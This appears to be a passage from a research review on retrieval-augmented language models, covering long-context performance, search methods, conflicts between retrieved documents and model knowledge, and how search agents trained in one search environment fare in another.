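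Performance dropped by a similar amount when the evidence came immediately before the question, so the distance between them was not the only cause. The paper proposes prompting the model to recite the evidence before solving the problem, which turns a long-context task into a short-context one.

This is compatible with Cao and colleagues' finding that adding documents helped. In their test, a longer list could include an answer that a shorter one had missed, and that benefit probably outweighed the harm from the extra length. Extra text can't help in this way when the answer is always present.

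The length result also limits the rival explanation, because a person would hardly find a problem harder after a long preamble if everything needed to solve it stood right before the question. Something about the models themselves makes them perform worse on long inputs. Training may be the cause, since a model can accept very long inputs without having been trained on many hard problems at that length. The small GPT-2 models of Zhang and colleagues, which failed on prompts longer than any in their training, would be an extreme case. But spreading attention over more tokens could also weaken a model trained on hard problems at every length. Distinguishing these causes would require training models on different mixtures of lengths.

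### Chunking and the presentation of results

Muthyam lost some answers to small chunks before any search ran. Larger units can also help the retriever itself a great deal. In *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026) used BRIGHT, a set of retrieval tasks that require reasoning. When they searched whole web pages instead of short chunks, the E5-Mistral retriever's average nDCG@10 over eight tasks rose from 15.8 to 44.2. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. However, there were also fewer items to search through, which makes the task easier for any retriever.

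Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, tested the effect of presenting the same search results in different ways. They used more recent commercial models and 116 questions about long records of past conversations. The agents searched either by keyword, with a pattern-matching tool called grep, or by vector similarity. The results either appeared directly in the context ("inline") or went to a file that the agent had to open. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the three strongest of five models. Chronos is the researchers' own harness, and the other harnesses are command-line products from the models' developers.

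| Model | Harness | Keyword, inline | Keyword, file | Vector, inline | Vector, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Chronos | 93.1 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 76.7 | 68.1 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Chronos | 89.7 | 87.1 | 81.9 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 93.1 | 55.2 | 75.9 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chronos | 91.4 | 79.3 | 82.8 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 81.9 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 |

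Inline keyword search beat inline vector search in every pairing of model and harness. Sen and colleagues attribute this to the questions, many of which depend on exact dates, counts or phrases, and they do not claim that keyword search is better in general.

Moving the results to a file lowered keyword scores by 11.3 points on average across all ten pairings. The biggest loss was 37.9 points, for GPT-5.4 in Codex. Vector scores rose in five pairings and fell in the other five, and the average hardly changed. Sen and colleagues point out that an agent given a file has to locate it, open it and use the contents in its answer, which adds steps where it can fail. They did not trace individual runs, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from those extra steps and how much from an unfamiliar way of working.

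Their second experiment varied how much irrelevant text surrounded the evidence. Each question came with the conversations needed to answer it plus unrelated ones. The total ranged from five conversations to the full record of 39 to 66. With vector search, accuracy fell by an average of 2.5 points over that range, with individual changes from a loss of 7.7 to a gain of 5.2. The agents read only what their searches returned, so this experiment tests the search and the model together.

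The keyword results in that experiment deserve little weight. Under Chronos, the published scores of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rise and fall by identical amounts, to a tenth of a point, across all five settings. Separate runs of three different models would be very unlikely to match so closely. The vector results are uncertain too. Both experiments include inline vector search over the full record, but Flash-Lite under Chronos scored 62.9% in one and 83.6% in the other. That 21-point gap between nominally identical conditions is much larger than the measured effect of the irrelevant text. The 37.9-point loss in Codex is harder to dismiss, but it is a single result.

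### Ideal documents and reworded questions

In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) separated retriever errors from model errors by asking each question with no documents, with only the correct documents, and with the top five results from a real retriever. They then altered the questions by adding redundant detail, making them more formal or more ambiguous, or misspelling 10% or 25% of the words. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

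Misspelled questions hurt performance badly when the models had no documents. With the correct documents in the context, the models mostly recovered, especially at the 10% level. A model can apparently use the passage to work out what a misspelled question means, but a retriever has to interpret the question before any passage is available.

On Natural Questions, the performance of the complete systems tracked that of their retrievers. For Llama-3.1-8B with one learned retriever, changes in the system's correctness correlated at 0.27 to 0.40 with changes in retrieval, but only 0.03 to 0.15 with changes in the model's answers from the correct documents. On the biomedical set BioASQ, by contrast, when the rewording added redundant detail, the correlation was 0.05 with retrieval and 0.35 with the model's own answers. The correlations are all modest, so neither component explains most of the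 individual changes.

The condition with correct documents also gives an upper limit on what better retrieval could achieve. On the original BioASQ questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.71 with the correct documents and 0.61 with the retriever's. Perfect retrieval would therefore add 10 points and leave the model 29 points short of a perfect score. Some of that shortfall is probably correct answers in different words, since Perçin and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the reference wording.

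### Retrievers on new collections and rewordings

Learned retrievers can also suffer from distribution shift. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) tested nine retrievers on 30 datasets. Qwen3-Embedding had an estimated nDCG@10 of 66.6 on Wikipedia collections but 32.0 on the general web, and every other retriever also did much worse on the web.

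This may be because the web datasets are harder, rather than because their text is unfamiliar. The web group includes MS MARCO, which Li and colleagues treat as familiar to retrievers, and BrowseComp-Plus, whose documents average more than 5,000 words and on which no retriever did well. After allowing for differences between datasets, the overall effect of collection type narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

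Comparing retrievers on the same dataset holds the difficulty constant. Qwen3-Embedding and ReasonEmbed are both built on the Qwen3 language model, but ReasonEmbed is specialised for queries that require reasoning. BM25 is not trained, so it has no training distribution that could differ from the dataset.

| Dataset | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding | ReasonEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHT (reasoning, average of 12 tasks) | 14.5 | 22.7 | 37.9 |
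| Natural Questions | 29.5 | 64.9 | 60.7 |
| HotpotQA | 60.1 | 76.8 | 44.4 |
| Quora (finding duplicate questions) | 76.9 | 89.0 | 48.5 |

ReasonEmbed scores 15 points higher than the other retriever on the tasks it was made for but 40 points lower on Quora, where it also loses to keyword matching. The two retrievers share a starting point, so these gaps are close to the effect of mismatch, but not exact, because their later training differed in more than subject matter.

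Li and colleagues also altered the queries of four datasets. On MS MARCO, misspelling a single word lowered the score of Contriever, an older retriever, by about 42%. The general-purpose retrievers built on large language models lost only 6% to 12%, but two specialised for reasoning lost about 27%. Swapping one word for a synonym was harder to handle, and lowered scores on MS MARCO by 22% to 27%. Some swaps damaged the question itself. In one published example, "come out" became "arriving out", which would make a human reader hesitate too.

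Query length also matters. GTE-Qwen2 was among the retrievers whose scores fell sharply when synonyms replaced words in MS MARCO queries, but when Abdallah and colleagues made similar replacements in BRIGHT queries, its score rose slightly, from 23.3 to 24.5. MS MARCO queries average six words, while those in BRIGHT average from about 90 tokens to more than 800, depending on the task, so one changed word matters far less. Yet replacing one to three words in the BRIGHT queries cut the score of ReasonIR, a retriever trained for reasoning, from 24.1 to 18.7. GTE-Qwen2's score did not fall with the same changes, so a harder task cannot fully explain ReasonIR's drop. Abdallah and colleagues suspect that ReasonIR's carefully structured training queries left it sensitive to other wordings, but they did not retrain it to check.

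A system would cope better with such failures if it could detect them. Abdallah and colleagues tested whether the relevance score of the top result predicts that a correct document is among the first ten. They measured the probability that a successful query has a higher top score than a failed one. Guessing would give 0.50, and BM25, the best of the 14 retrievers, reached 0.60.

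## Experiments in which retrieved text contradicts what the model learned

Retrieval is most useful when the world has changed since training, which is when the retrieved text contradicts the model's stored knowledge. The model may keep its stored answer when the document is right, for example by naming Messi's old club despite a current match report in its context. It may also adopt a false answer from a document when it would have answered correctly without it.

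### Why one rule of trust cannot remove both errors

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions on which the retrieved document contradicts the answer the model learned in training, and exactly one of the two is right each time (all numbers are invented). The first model always follows the document, the second always keeps its learned answer, and the third follows 95% of the correct documents and 40% of the false ones.

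| Correct documents out of 100 | Always follow | Always keep | Judge each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 10 | 91.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 77.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 70.5 |

If a model trusts all retrieved documents more, it rejects fewer correct ones but accepts more false ones. Trusting them all less has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors, the model has to tell correct documents from false ones.

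A fixed rule also does worse when the share of correct documents shifts. Under the conditions in the first row, always following the document is the better of the two fixed rules. If a model learns this rule in training and live conditions resemble the last row, its score falls from 90 to 30. A model trained under those live conditions would learn to keep its stored answer and score 70, so the mismatch accounts for 40 points of the drop and the harder environment for the other 20.

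*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, news and sports records, with the answers in the documents altered by amounts ranging from slight to absurd. When only GPT-4o's stored answer was right, the model switched to the document's false answer 60.8% of the time. When only the document was right, it kept its own wrong answer 4.1% of the time. For Claude Opus, the most accurate of the six, the figures were 31.3% and 4.2%.

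Wu and colleagues then tried a correction that compares the model's confidence with and without the document and keeps the answer with the higher relative confidence. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from false documents fell from 30.4% to 10.7% of all cases, but errors from rejecting correct documents rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. These figures weight correct and false documents equally. If nine documents in ten were correct and the error rates stayed the same, accuracy would be about 84.5% without the correction and at most 82.6% with it.

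### Altered textbooks

A school's tutoring system should follow the textbook even where the model learned something else. In *KnowShiftQA*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do this, using 3,005 multiple-choice questions on middle-school science, geography and history. Real disagreements between textbooks and models are too scattered to collect easily, so the researchers created them by replacing the true answer throughout a textbook paragraph with a plausible false one and adjusting the surrounding statements to fit. They then counted the false answer as correct. In one altered paragraph, for example, night-vision goggles detect ultraviolet light instead of infrared.

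The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows how each model did when it received the altered paragraph directly, with no search.

| Model and retriever | Original textbooks | Altered textbooks | Altered paragraph supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, learned retriever | 96.6 | 69.7 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o, learned retriever plus BM25 | 97.1 | 73.7 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, learned retriever | 87.5 | 62.6 | 77.8 |
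| Llama-3-8B, learned retriever plus BM25 | 88.5 | 66.0 | 77.8 |

The full systems lost 22 to 27 points, but much of that loss occurred because the retriever missed the right paragraph, not because the model overrode it with a stored answer. With the original textbooks, a model could still answer such questions from memory, but with the altered ones its memory gives the wrong answer. The combined retriever ranked the right paragraph first for 84.4% of questions, and GPT-4o answered 87.1% correctly when it had that paragraph. Multiplying the two gives 73.5%, almost exactly the measured 73.7%, and the same calculation comes within a point of the measured accuracy for the other three systems. Of GPT-4o's 23-point drop with this retriever, roughly 13 points therefore come from missed paragraphs and 10 from how it used the paragraphs it had.

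At least some of those 10 points reflect the difficulty of combining an altered fact with stored knowledge, rather than a failure to accept the altered fact. GPT-4o scored 92% to 95% on the three kinds of question that need only the paragraph, but 81% and 70% on the two kinds that also need stored knowledge. For example, one altered paragraph says that the Golgi apparatus carries out cellular respiration, and the question asks who discovered the organelle responsible for the process that produces ATP. The model has to accept the false fact and then recall that Camillo Golgi discovered the Golgi apparatus. On the harder of these two kinds, scores ranged from 34% for Mistral-7B to 79% for the reasoning model o1-preview.

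### New documentation for changed code libraries

Programming libraries provide real contradictions because their functions change after a model has learned the old versions. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes that Python libraries such as NumPy and SciPy released after December 2023. They tested 11 models whose training data ended before then: three sizes each of DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama, four sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, and GPT-4o mini.

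Each model had to write a short program using the changed function. It received either a brief note describing the change or the note plus the official documentation. Another language model judged whether the program at least tried to use the change. Ashik and colleagues then ran the programs that did against the new version of the library.

| Context | Programs that adopted the change | Of those, programs that ran |
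|---|---|---|
| Note only | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| Note and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

GPT-4o mini did best. With the documentation, 265 of its 270 programs used the change and 195 ran. Across all models, the 128 changes to existing functions were the hardest, with 87% of programs adopting the change and 58% of those running. The 97 newly introduced functions had no old version to contradict, whereas Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most with what the models had learned.

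Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the share of programs that ran from 66% to about 74%. Even then, 195 of the 2,970 programs did not adopt the change. About 56 of these visibly used the old function, either alone or mixed with the new one. Old knowledge probably influenced more programs than that, since the biggest group of failures omitted the change. In one program from that group, GPT-4o mini called NumPy's long-standing `unique` function instead of the new `unique_values`.

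The crashes are weaker evidence of conflict. Nearly half of them had causes unrelated to the update, such as syntax errors, and the study has no matching test on unchanged functions to measure how often these models write broken code anyway. Current coding models are also far stronger, so the rates are little evidence of how they would perform.

### Outdated documents among current ones

A live collection often contains both the old and the new version of a fact. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed and tested models on 10,000 questions about them. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the most current information. Every input in the table contains one current passage and two distractors. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage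 of wrong ones. In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty.

| Model | No outdated passage | One outdated passage added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0 / 4.3 | 80.8 / 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4 / 4.9 | 68.5 / 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2 / 4.1 | 53.7 / 19.9 |

One outdated passage lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 12 points, whereas four more distractors lowered it by less than half a point. Passage order also mattered, although it had barely affected average accuracy in Cao and colleagues' tests, which had no planted contradictions. Llama-3.1-70B answered 88% correctly with the newest passage first and 74% with the oldest first. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the oldest first, answering 62% correctly, compared with 41% with the newest first. The dates were the same in both orders, so neither model was relying on them consistently.

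Filtering documents by date before the model reads them involves a similar trade-off. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine penalise old pages, the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models with official guidance that had once been correct. It used 317 reversals of guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy, and counted only questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval. A single outdated document, labelled with its year, overturned 37% of those answers for a Qwen2.5 model and 30% for a Llama-3.1 model. Adding an instruction to follow the document raised the rates to 75% and 66%. Models followed matching current documents in 97% to 100% of trials.

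GPT-5.5 was no more resistant to contradicting text. When given one outdated document, it changed 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right. The test probably included the instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge, in which case the model was partly following that instruction.

In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document and question the same for 50 reversals and changed only the stated date of the question. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched answers correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The large models can evidently apply an expiry date. A publication date is much weaker evidence that guidance has lapsed, because plenty of old guidance is still valid.

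### What predicts which source wins

A model's confidence in its stored answer has a modest effect. In ClashEval, a 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its answer without the document made it 1 to 4.5 points less likely to prefer the document. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, used the popularity of a question's subject as a stand-in for how well the model knew the fact. The 450 questions were mostly about creative works, and each followed a single false sentence.

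GPT-5.5 gave the answer in the false sentence 98.4% of the time, with almost no difference between obscure and famous subjects. When it had stated its own answer earlier in the conversation, it switched to the false one for 95% of obscure subjects and 71% of famous ones. It answered only 62% of the questions correctly unaided, so in many cases there was no correct answer to override.

How often a fact changes may matter more than its popularity. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the published version of a keynote at ECIR 2025, reports that models were least likely to change their answers to match contradicting text when the facts were changeable or disputed, a group that includes the facts that most need retrieval. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but measured changeability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata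 entry, and most of the facts tested were stable.

Models are less likely to adopt a retrieved claim when it is implausible. Without a retrieved document, GPT-4o answered that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 20 mg. It changed its answer to match a document that gave the correct dose of 30 mg, and also one that gave a false dose of 45 mg, but it answered 20 mg again when the document gave 300 mg. Wu and colleagues found the same tendency across their question sets.

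*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with false but professional-looking documents, written to contradict 86 facts that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro all reliably knew. In multiple-choice tests, the models adopted the false answer in most cases, and only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. They adopted false answers much less often on an older benchmark with more blatant falsehoods. In realistic writing tasks that included the documents, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible ones but only about a quarter of the most plausible.

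The wording of the prompt had the largest effect of all. Jeripity Venkata gave five models the same 100 questions and false sentences with two different instructions. Told to use only the document, every model followed it every time. Told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, they followed it at these rates:

| Model | Followed the false document |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6% |
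| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71% |

An instruction like this resembles the fixed rules in the invented example. It protects against false documents, but the experiment doesn't show how many useful corrections the models would also have rejected, because it included no correct documents that contradicted a wrong stored answer.

Model size is a less reliable predictor of how well a model handles these conflicts. The 70-billion-parameter model handled outdated Wikipedia passages best, but Ahmed and colleagues found no systematic difference between small and large models in how often outdated guidance misled them. Reasoning about a conflict helps only if it carries over into the answer. In the multiple-choice tests of Luo and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models noted the conflict in their reasoning substantially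 more often than in the explanation shown to the user. Training also matters. After fine-tuning, QueryLM, which had been trained to search during pretraining, followed false evidence more closely than its baseline did.

### Edited documents and real updates

Researchers can test whether a model took its answer from a document by changing one fact in the text and checking whether the answer changes with it. Accuracy on the original document can't establish this, because the model may have already known the answer. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) therefore uses matched pairs of original and edited documents to measure accuracy separately from whether the model's answers follow the text.

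The researchers' goal determines whether following the edit counts as a success. "Ultraviolet" is the correct answer to the night-vision question in KnowShiftQA, but ClashEval would count following the edit as an error. A model could therefore improve on one benchmark and get worse on the other without becoming any better at judging documents.

Edited documents may also exaggerate how often models keep their old answers when given a genuine correction. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) gave models real, unedited documents containing the right answers to questions the models had answered wrongly. Across six question sets, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B kept their old answers 0.1% to 6.2% of the time. An earlier study with edited documents had reported up to 20% on Natural Questions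 and 75% on the news set NewsQA.

The realism of the documents is only one possible reason for this gap. Kortukov and colleagues selected questions that the models got wrong, and a model's wrong answers are often guesses that are easy to give up, whereas edited documents usually contradict facts that the model knows well. In about a fifth of cases, Llama-2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B switched from their old answer to a different wrong one. The models were more likely to keep an old answer if it appeared in the document. This matters in practice because a page about a change often mentions what came before it, as a report on Messi's move to Miami would mention Paris.

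For many real updates, the model has no stored answer that the new text could contradict. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) therefore puts invented events dated after a model's training cutoff in a separate category. Real updates also tend to come with dates, explanations and other pages that agree, whereas an edited paragraph contradicts everything else the model has learned about the subject. But outdated guidance was once correct and is also supported by genuine sources, which may be why it misled models so easily in tests by Ahmed and colleagues.

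## Search agents trained in one search environment and tested in another

A search agent chooses its own queries, so a new search environment can change both what it finds and how well it reads. A model fine-tuned on ready-made passages learns only to read them, but a search agent must also learn when to search, how to word a query and when to stop. Habits that worked in training may work less well in another environment. Most of the experiments below keep the harness and change what a search returns, whereas *CHART* changes the harness.

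### How reinforcement learning trains a search agent

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts questions with known answers. Each attempt, including its searches, is called a rollout. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to label individual queries as good or bad.

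A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times and compares the rewards. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same question. Training makes the model's tokens more likely in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely in the others. It skips the tokens of the search results, as QueryLM's pretraining did.

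If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. All queries in a successful attempt get the same credit, including any that found nothing useful.

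How often an agent searches depends on the search engine it trains with. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of four engines that searched the same copy of Wikipedia. With an engine that returned random passages, the agent soon stopped searching. With BM25, it searched more and more often to make up for weak results. With a stronger retriever based on learned similarity, it settled on a moderate number of searches.

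### Why training rarely uses the live web

Training with a live search engine is expensive because the agent attempts each question several times. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SearchGym* that one pass through 30,000 questions, with eight attempts per question and three searches per attempt, takes 720,000 searches and costs more than $500 at commercial rates. One pass is affordable, but comparing training methods takes many runs. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) needed about 100 for *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, and used only a local copy of Wikipedia because of the cost.

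Training with live search is also slow. *ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,018 seconds of tool-call time when training with live Google text search and 457 seconds with a local Wikipedia index. Live training is hard to repeat because search results change, so one training run may beat another only because the search engine returned better pages that week.

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, trained a search agent on the live web. Each training step involved 4,096 attempts with up to ten tool calls each, so they spread the work over 50 servers. Some websites blocked the crawler or sent it irrelevant content, and search providers limited the number of requests per second. To save money, the system stored search results and reused them for identical queries within a set period, such as seven days, so the training environment was only partly live.

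A fixed copy of Wikipedia is the usual substitute for live search, but researchers also simulate search. SearchGym uses an ordinary search index over about 3,600 invented pages on fictional people, places and organisations. In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the agent write its own search results from stored knowledge during training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes a separate model trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict what search engines and other tools return.

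### The transfer results side by side

The table below compares the percentage scores of agents tested outside their training environment. Zhang and colleagues tested both the locally trained and the web-trained version of ASearcher, an earlier agent. GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch are sets of difficult research tasks, and Bamboogle is a set of 125 questions that require combining facts. The table also includes results from *SAGE*, in which Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Wikipedia and tested them with Google.

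| Study and test | Trained with | Tested with | Score | Comparison score | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, five question sets | Standard Wikipedia copy | Fuller copy | 43.7 | 49.5, trained on the fuller copy | Mismatch cost of 5.8 |
| Jin and colleagues, three question sets | BM25 | Approximate vector search | 29.5 | 28.6, trained with that search | Mismatch cost of −0.9 |
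| Yan and colleagues, five sets of questions about images | Local Wikipedia | Google | 48.8 | 50.7, trained with Google | Mismatch cost of 1.9 |
| ASearcher, GAIA | Local search | Live web | 26.2 | 38.8, trained on the web | Mismatch cost of 12.6 |
| ASearcher, xbench-DeepSearch | Local search | Live web | 43.0 | 32.0, trained on the web | Mismatch cost of −11.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, GAIA | SearchGym's simulation | Live web | 42.7 | 38.8, web-trained ASearcher | Difference between two methods |
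| Fan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Self-written results | Real search | 47.9 | 30.2, tested with self-written results | Raw drop of −17.7 |
| Fan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Self-written results | Real search | 35.5 to 41.6 | 43.1, tested with self-written results | Raw drop of 1.5 to 7.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, GAIA | Wikipedia | Google | 24.0 | 15.6, trained on other questions, also with Wikipedia | Effect of the training questions |
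| Zheng and colleagues, Bamboogle | Live web | Live web | 72.8 | 65.6, R1-Searcher | Difference between two systems |

The first five rows give a mismatch cost because each compares agents whose training differed mainly in the search environment. A negative value means the agent trained outside the test environment did better. The other rows have no agent trained by the same method in the test environment, so a developer can't use them to estimate the gain from training there.

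### Missing evidence in the standard Wikipedia copy

Many researchers train search agents on a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Zhao and colleagues found that this copy lacked 295,331 of the documents that support the answers in three popular question sets. It also lacked evidence that the agent would have needed for 3,321 of their own 9,000 training questions.

Such questions would do little harm if the agent always failed on them, because it would get no training signal. But Qwen3-8B often knew the answers already. When Zhao and colleagues trained it with Search-R1, a common method that rewards only the final answer, it answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once. It got 831 of these right on every attempt, which also gave no signal. On the other 866, nearly 10% of the training set, training probably often rewarded a lucky guess from memory along with whatever searches came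 before it.

Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained the model with Search-R1 and three methods that also give credit for individual search steps. The table gives average exact match (EM) over five question sets.

| Method | Trained on standard, tested on standard | Trained on standard, tested on fuller | Trained on fuller, tested on standard | Trained on fuller, tested on fuller |
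|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 36.2 | 43.7 | 39.9 | 49.5 |
| GiGPO | 36.9 | 44.1 | 37.8 | 47.2 |
| IGPO | 36.4 | 43.7 | 40.5 | 49.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 35.8 | 42.6 | 35.6 | 44.6 |

Agents trained on the standard copy scored 2 to 6 points lower on the fuller copy than agents trained on the fuller copy. A developer who compared only an agent's scores on the two copies would have missed this gap. The Search-R1 agent trained on the standard copy gained 7.5 points when it moved to the fuller copy, because more questions became answerable, but it still scored 5.8 points lower than it would have if trained there.

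All 5.8 points count as mismatch cost under the definition, but unfamiliarity with the fuller copy explains little of the gap. With three of the four methods, agents trained on the fuller copy also scored higher on the standard copy, by 0.9 to 4.1 points. If unfamiliar collections were the main problem, agents trained on the standard copy should have scored higher there. The advantage of training on the fuller copy was only 1.3 to 2.2 points larger when the test also used that copy, and some of this difference may come from the larger number of answerable test questions.

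Zhao and colleagues then removed the 3,321 questions from training and compared the two copies again. The difference in EM fell to between 0.22 and 1.03 points. Their tables are inconsistent about which copy did better for three of the four methods, so only the size of these differences is usable.

This last experiment also helps explain the 5.8-point difference. With Search-R1, the agent scored 43.7 after training on all 9,000 questions with the standard copy, about 46 after training on only the answerable ones, and 49.5 after training on all 9,000 with the fuller copy. Removing the unanswerable questions recovered a little over 2 points, and making them answerable added about 3.5 more. The standard copy seems to have hurt training both by producing misleading rewards and by leaving fewer useful questions to learn from.

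A developer can avoid this problem without using the live web. Xu and colleagues had a language model write the training questions from documents in the same 2018 copy, and kept a question only if a search agent reached the same answer in at least one of several attempts. Zhang and colleagues kept a link between two SearchGym pages only if at least 5 of 15 test queries found the target page.

### Small gaps between search engines

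Jin and colleagues tested the effect of changing the search engine while keeping the documents the same. They trained separate agents with BM25, a learned retriever using approximate search, and the same retriever using exact search. They then tested each agent with all three engines, and with Google, on 512 questions from Bamboogle, the science test GPQA and the fact-finding test SimpleQA.

Each agent trained with one of the three training engines was also tested with the other two, which gives six swaps. With each question set weighted equally, the agent trained with a different engine scored slightly higher than the one trained with the test engine in five of the six swaps, and the differences ranged from 2.6 points higher to 0.3 points lower. Differences this small could easily be chance with 512 questions, but there is no sign of a substantial drop in score from switching engines. The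 shift was also narrow, since all three engines returned passages from the same Wikipedia copy.

The agents' average scores were 16 to 20 points higher with Google than with the search engines they were trained on. Most of this gain came from SimpleQA, where scores reached 54% to 60%. A better search engine can therefore outweigh any harm from unfamiliar results. Since no agent was trained with Google, these figures don't show how much such training would have added.

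Yan and colleagues trained two versions of an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about pictures and can search by text or by image. One version trained with Google text search and the other with a 2025 copy of Wikipedia, each for one pass through the training data. The version trained with Google scored 1.88 points higher.

This is one of the cleanest comparisons available, but the environments differed only in their text search. For image search, both versions used the same stored Google results in training and in testing. A fifth of the reward also depended on whether the agent was right to use a tool, regardless of what the tool returned. That probably made the local version less sensitive to gaps in Wikipedia, and an agent rewarded only for its final answers might lose more. The gap could also grow with longer training.

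In another test, Yan and colleagues took 246 cases in which the locally trained agent had searched by text, and gave it results for the same queries from either Google or the local index. The agent answered 64.1% correctly with Google's results and 56.1% with the local ones. They call this empirical proof that the agent learned a search skill that works with any engine. The test shows that the agent benefits from better results, but it doesn't include a live-trained agent, which might have written better queries for Google.

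Xu and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They trained Qwen2.5 agents of 3 and 7 billion parameters with the 2018 Wikipedia copy and tested them with Google, which supplied three snippets per search. On GAIA, the larger agent scored 24.0% after training on questions the researchers generated, compared with 15.6% and 14.6% after training on existing questions. The agent that scored 14.6% also trained with a different reward, which may partly explain its lower score. On a set of expert-level questions that need searching, the agent trained on generated questions scored 7.0%, while one of the comparison agents scored 8.0%. Better training questions evidently still help after a change of search engine, but every agent trained on Wikipedia, so how much this lowered their scores is unknown.

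### Agents that already know many of the answers

All these gaps can look smaller than they are because agents can answer some questions from memory, and those questions don't test how well they search. The agent that Jin and colleagues trained and tested with random passages still averaged 24.1% over seven question sets, more than half the 43.0% averaged by the agent with the best engine.

Fan and colleagues removed the search engine from training. Their agent writes a query, writes the search results itself, and reasons from them. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way averaged 43.1% on six question sets with no search engine. The best Search-R1 agent built on the same model averaged 40.4%. That agent trained on Wikipedia and used Google in the test.

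When Fan and colleagues replaced the self-written search results with real ones, three of four models improved. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 35.2% to as much as 41.9%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 30.2% to as much as 47.9%. The researchers had first used rules to remove patterns from the real results that never appeared in training, so the agents saw new facts but not an entirely new format. The gains are also weak evidence about mismatch, because real search supplies information that the models lack.

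Llama-3.1-8B did worse when Fan and colleagues replaced its self-written search results with real ones. Its average score fell to between 35.5% and 41.6%, depending on how many results they replaced. Most of the loss was on simple factual questions, where its stored knowledge was strong. On Natural Questions, its score fell from 48.0% to between 33.2% and 39.6%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference between self-written and external information may be responsible. The questions did not get harder, and the model could have kept its own answers, so misusing the real results must have contributed to the drop. Some of those results may also have been misleading, which could hurt even an agent trained on real results.

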